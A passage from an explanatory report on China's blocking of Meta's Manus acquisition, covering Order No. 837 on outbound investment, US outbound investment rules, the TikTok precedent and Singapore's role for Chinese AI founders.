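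Bloomberg's sources attributed the restrictions to the Manus sale. The NDRC did not respond to Bloomberg, and its spokesman later denied that it had ever required Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment. The report and the denial can both be accurate, because companies may need permission to accept foreign investment without being required to refuse it. But a slow decision during a funding round may do as much damage as a refusal.

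MiroMind's case is better documented because its founder, Chen Tianqiao, spoke on the record. Chen made a fortune from online games in China and now lives in California. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*, he said officials had contacted the company in March and cautioned it against moving technology out of China unilaterally. That warning is narrower than an instruction not to relocate. Dai Jifeng, a former MiroMind scientist, had told the Washington Post that the company tried to force him to move overseas, which Chen denied.

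MiroMind responded by separating its Chinese and foreign businesses. Its staff may no longer share information or code across the border, and it keeps transfers of people, data and assets to a minimum. Chen compared this to "cutting off our own limbs". MiroMind also suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*. Officials had wanted to stop technology from leaving, but Chinese users also lost access to a product.

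Bloomberg's sources said StepFun, by contrast, was closing its overseas entities and bringing its capital back to China, which could take months and lead to a large tax bill. The company was considering a $500 million stock market listing in Hong Kong, and Beijing had restricted such listings by Chinese businesses with offshore parent companies.

China may also have extended its controls on staff. In *Le traumatisme Manus*, Bada (2026) reported in August that engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to leave the country. If so, the authorities can now keep know-how in China without waiting for a deal to review.

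### Order No. 837 and a worked example

The State Council approved its outbound investment regulations, Order No. 837, on 17 April, ten days before the Manus decision, according to the law firm Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). It published them on 1 June. The regulations were already in the State Council's legislative plan for 2025, and officials said drafting took more than a year, so work began before the sale to Meta. The case could still have influenced later drafts, since the ministry's inquiry opened in January. But neither the text nor the official explanation mentions any specific case, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*.

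To see how the order works, suppose two founders living in Beijing run an AI startup there. They set up a company in Singapore, transfer the startup's code to it and send ten engineers to work for it. A year later they sell the Singapore company to an American buyer.

The order applies from the moment the founders set up the Singapore company. Article 2 covers investors in China, including companies and individual residents, who directly or indirectly acquire ownership or control of a business abroad. Freshfields reads this as covering the transfer of Chinese-made technology to a Singapore or Cayman holding company. The founders would therefore have to make any required filings and obtain any required approvals at this stage. If the move might affect national security, the NDRC and MOFCOM could review it under Article 15 before any American buyer appeared.

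Article 13 applies to the code and the engineers only if China controls the technology involved. The founders may not transfer prohibited technology or data, and they need authorization to transfer anything restricted. Sending technical staff abroad counts as a transfer, as does training foreign colleagues or guiding them remotely from Beijing. The government would still have to show that the code contained controlled technology, which was the difficulty with an export case against Manus. Because the article concerns investors who send or organise staff, it would be harder to apply to an engineer who resigned and found a job in Singapore independently.

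The sale a year later falls under Article 15 again, because the review also covers "transfers or disposals" of overseas assets. The authorities only need to find that the sale may affect national security, even if it involves no controlled technology. Order No. 837 applies more directly than the foreign investment rules China used against Manus, because it treats the Singapore company as a Chinese investment abroad.

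Some gaps remain. If the founders had become residents of Singapore and closed the Beijing startup before the sale, it would be less clear who the Chinese investor was, and China might have to return to the review it used against Manus.

An investor that refuses to comply when an investment is prohibited faces a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested, which would be at most $20 million on a $2 billion investment. The authorities can also order the investor to dispose of assets, bar it from further activity and personally fine its directors, lawyers and compliance staff. The penalties do not apply directly to the American buyer, but it could lose the company it paid for. Freshfields therefore advises buyers to check how a target with Chinese origins moved abroad and whether it had the necessary clearance.

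Freshfields also predicted that reviewers would give more weight to a deal's substance than to its legal form, as other lawyers believe they did with Manus. It made this prediction in June, before the government had issued the detailed rules on thresholds and deadlines, and the prediction relies heavily on the unexplained Manus decision.

### American limits on the same investments

The American outbound rules that took effect in January 2025 remain in force for now. They ban investment in Chinese companies whose AI systems meet certain criteria for intended use or the computing power used in training, and require investors to notify the Treasury of some other AI deals. The Treasury received about 100 notifications covering AI and semiconductors in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number does not show how many investments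 Americans abandoned because of the rules.

Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law on 18 December 2025, eleven days before Meta announced the Manus purchase. The Treasury proposed new rules under that law on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that they would ban American investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an AI system. The rules would no longer distinguish between systems by use or computing power.

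The proposal would also close the gaps that Benchmark's lawyers relied on when they advised that Manus was neither an AI developer nor a Chinese company. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that the new definition of AI includes agent software. The rules would also cover a company if a Chinese citizen could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China, wherever it had its formal headquarters. Rhodium thinks the wider location test is probably meant to prevent a "Manus 2.0". A repeat of the Benchmark round would very likely be illegal if the founders were still Chinese citizens, even after a move to Singapore.

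The proposed Treasury rule is not retroactive, and the law requires a final version by 13 March 2027, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Americans might therefore still be able to buy shares in some Chinese AI companies after those companies go public.

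An American venture fund would need Beijing's approval to invest in a private company such as Moonshot, and under the proposed American rules the investment would be illegal even if Beijing agreed. So the Chinese restrictions may reduce investment in these companies less than they first appear to, because the United States is preparing to block much of the same money.

The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes each government's moves as a response to the other's. That fits the reported Chinese warnings, which followed both the American rules and the Manus sale, but it doesn't explain the legislation as well, because both countries had begun theirs before the sale. Order No. 837 makes retaliation easier. Freshfields warns that a foreign company could face liability in China if it cuts ties with a Chinese business to comply with another country's sanctions.

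### How the TikTok case compares

The United States has also tried to reverse a completed deal between two foreign companies. In August 2020 President Trump, acting on a CFIUS review, ordered ByteDance to give up the assets it used to run TikTok in the United States. The order concerned ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app which it merged into TikTok. Both companies were incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and Musical.ly was based in Shanghai. American jurisdiction depended on the app's business in the United States, which was a firmer connection than China had to Manus. Musical.ly had a large American audience, while Manus had moved its core staff out of China and blocked Chinese users.

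The 2020 order named the companies and cited "credible evidence" that ByteDance might threaten national security, but did not describe the evidence. The government gave fuller reasons in court after Congress passed a separate law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Its lawyers argued that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users and manipulate what they saw.

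ByteDance could challenge both measures in court, while Meta had no comparable opportunity in China. American law protects the president's decision in a CFIUS case from judicial review, but a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that companies are entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. ByteDance's case against the 2020 order stalled without a ruling. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected its challenge to the 2024 law in January 2025, relying on the risk to users' data.

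The remedies also differed. ByteDance eventually had to sell a majority stake in TikTok's US operations, but it kept the rest of its business and had years to fight and negotiate. China ordered the parties to cancel the Manus purchase, and Manus was independent again about four months later. The American process gave ByteDance more protection, but the security risk that the government had described remained for years.

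### Lost buyers, departing founders and Singapore

Critics worry that Chinese startups will lose both investors and buyers. American pension funds and university endowments supplied much of the venture capital that supported China's technology sector for two decades, according to Bloomberg. Early investors also need a way to sell their stakes, and they can often do that sooner through a sale to a large American company than through a stock market listing. Manus found Chinese money quickly in the October round that AsiaOne reported, but it was reportedly growing fast, and weaker companies may not be able to do the same.

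Ambitious founders may also leave China earlier. Bloomberg warned that the pressure could lead some to abandon their operations there. Order No. 837 adds to the incentive to leave early, because founders who start a company and develop its technology abroad have much less to move out of China later. MiroMind's withdrawal from the Chinese market is consistent with this, though it is one company and its founder had lived abroad for 16 years.

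The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Its leading example is Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who returned to China after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. Yang returned long before the Manus case, so his example shows how attractive China can be, but not how founders have reacted to the new controls.

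Singapore's appeal as a base depends on what a company wants from it. Asia Times wrote that "Singapore washing" had reached a critical limit, which matters to a country that hopes to host both American and Chinese companies. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that most of the founders, investors and advisers interviewed in June did not expect a general ban on moving technology out of China. Ellen Cheng, a Singapore-based entrepreneur who works with Chinese AI founders, said the founders were largely unfazed and already knew that Chinese rules on talent and data would follow them abroad. An adviser who helps Chinese companies set up in the region said they were waiting to see how officials would apply the order. Cheng and the adviser both have a professional interest in Chinese companies continuing to expand abroad.

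Before the order took effect, Liu Tingting, a lawyer who advises Chinese companies going abroad, forecast that investment in sensitive sectors would slow in the short term. She expected that companies unsure whether they need approval would probably ask for it. "Where do you draw the line? It's not that clear," she said.

The United States has since made Singapore less convenient for AI companies too. A rule effective 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent there but exempts qualifying users with an American parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Manus might have qualified for the exemption under Meta, but would not as an independent company. Chinese founders can still use Singapore to reach foreign customers, but it now offers them less protection from either government.

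### A single case or a wider policy?

The Manus order may have been a narrow response to a company that left China and then sold itself without asking, but that would not explain the reported warnings to Moonshot and StepFun. Neither had tried to escape Chinese oversight by moving to Singapore, yet officials reportedly told both to seek approval for American money. The commentary by Yuyuan Tantian and the NDRC's assurance that China still welcomes foreign investment do support the narrow reading. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, told AFP that Beijing had previously tolerated moves to Singapore, and that the order was mainly a signal to China's own technology leaders not to bypass national rules.

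Those warnings fit better with a general bar on selling Chinese AI companies to Americans, but they covered investment as well as sales and left room for approval. Order No. 837 also sets up a review rather than a ban on sales to Americans. Officials could still impose a bar in practice by never approving any important deal, but one blocked sale is too little evidence to show that they do.

Others see the case as protection for Chinese industry. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, argues that China encourages companies to expand abroad but wants to keep strategic AI talent and technology within its own plans for self-reliance. Manus's move from an American owner to mainly Chinese backers is consistent with that argument. Ordinary industrial protection is a weaker explanation, because Manus did not serve the Chinese market and Meta was not using it to compete there. Restricting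 American capital also hurts the companies China would presumably want to protect.

The evidence best fits a policy of requiring permission. Officials reportedly told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American money "unless explicitly approved", and Chen recalled a warning against moving technology "unilaterally". Order No. 837 gives the authorities a say in both the move and the sale. On this reading, Beijing objected in the Manus case to losing control over who owned the technology and where the engineers worked. It could still approve the sale of a less important AI company to an American buyer, which would be strong evidence against a general ban.
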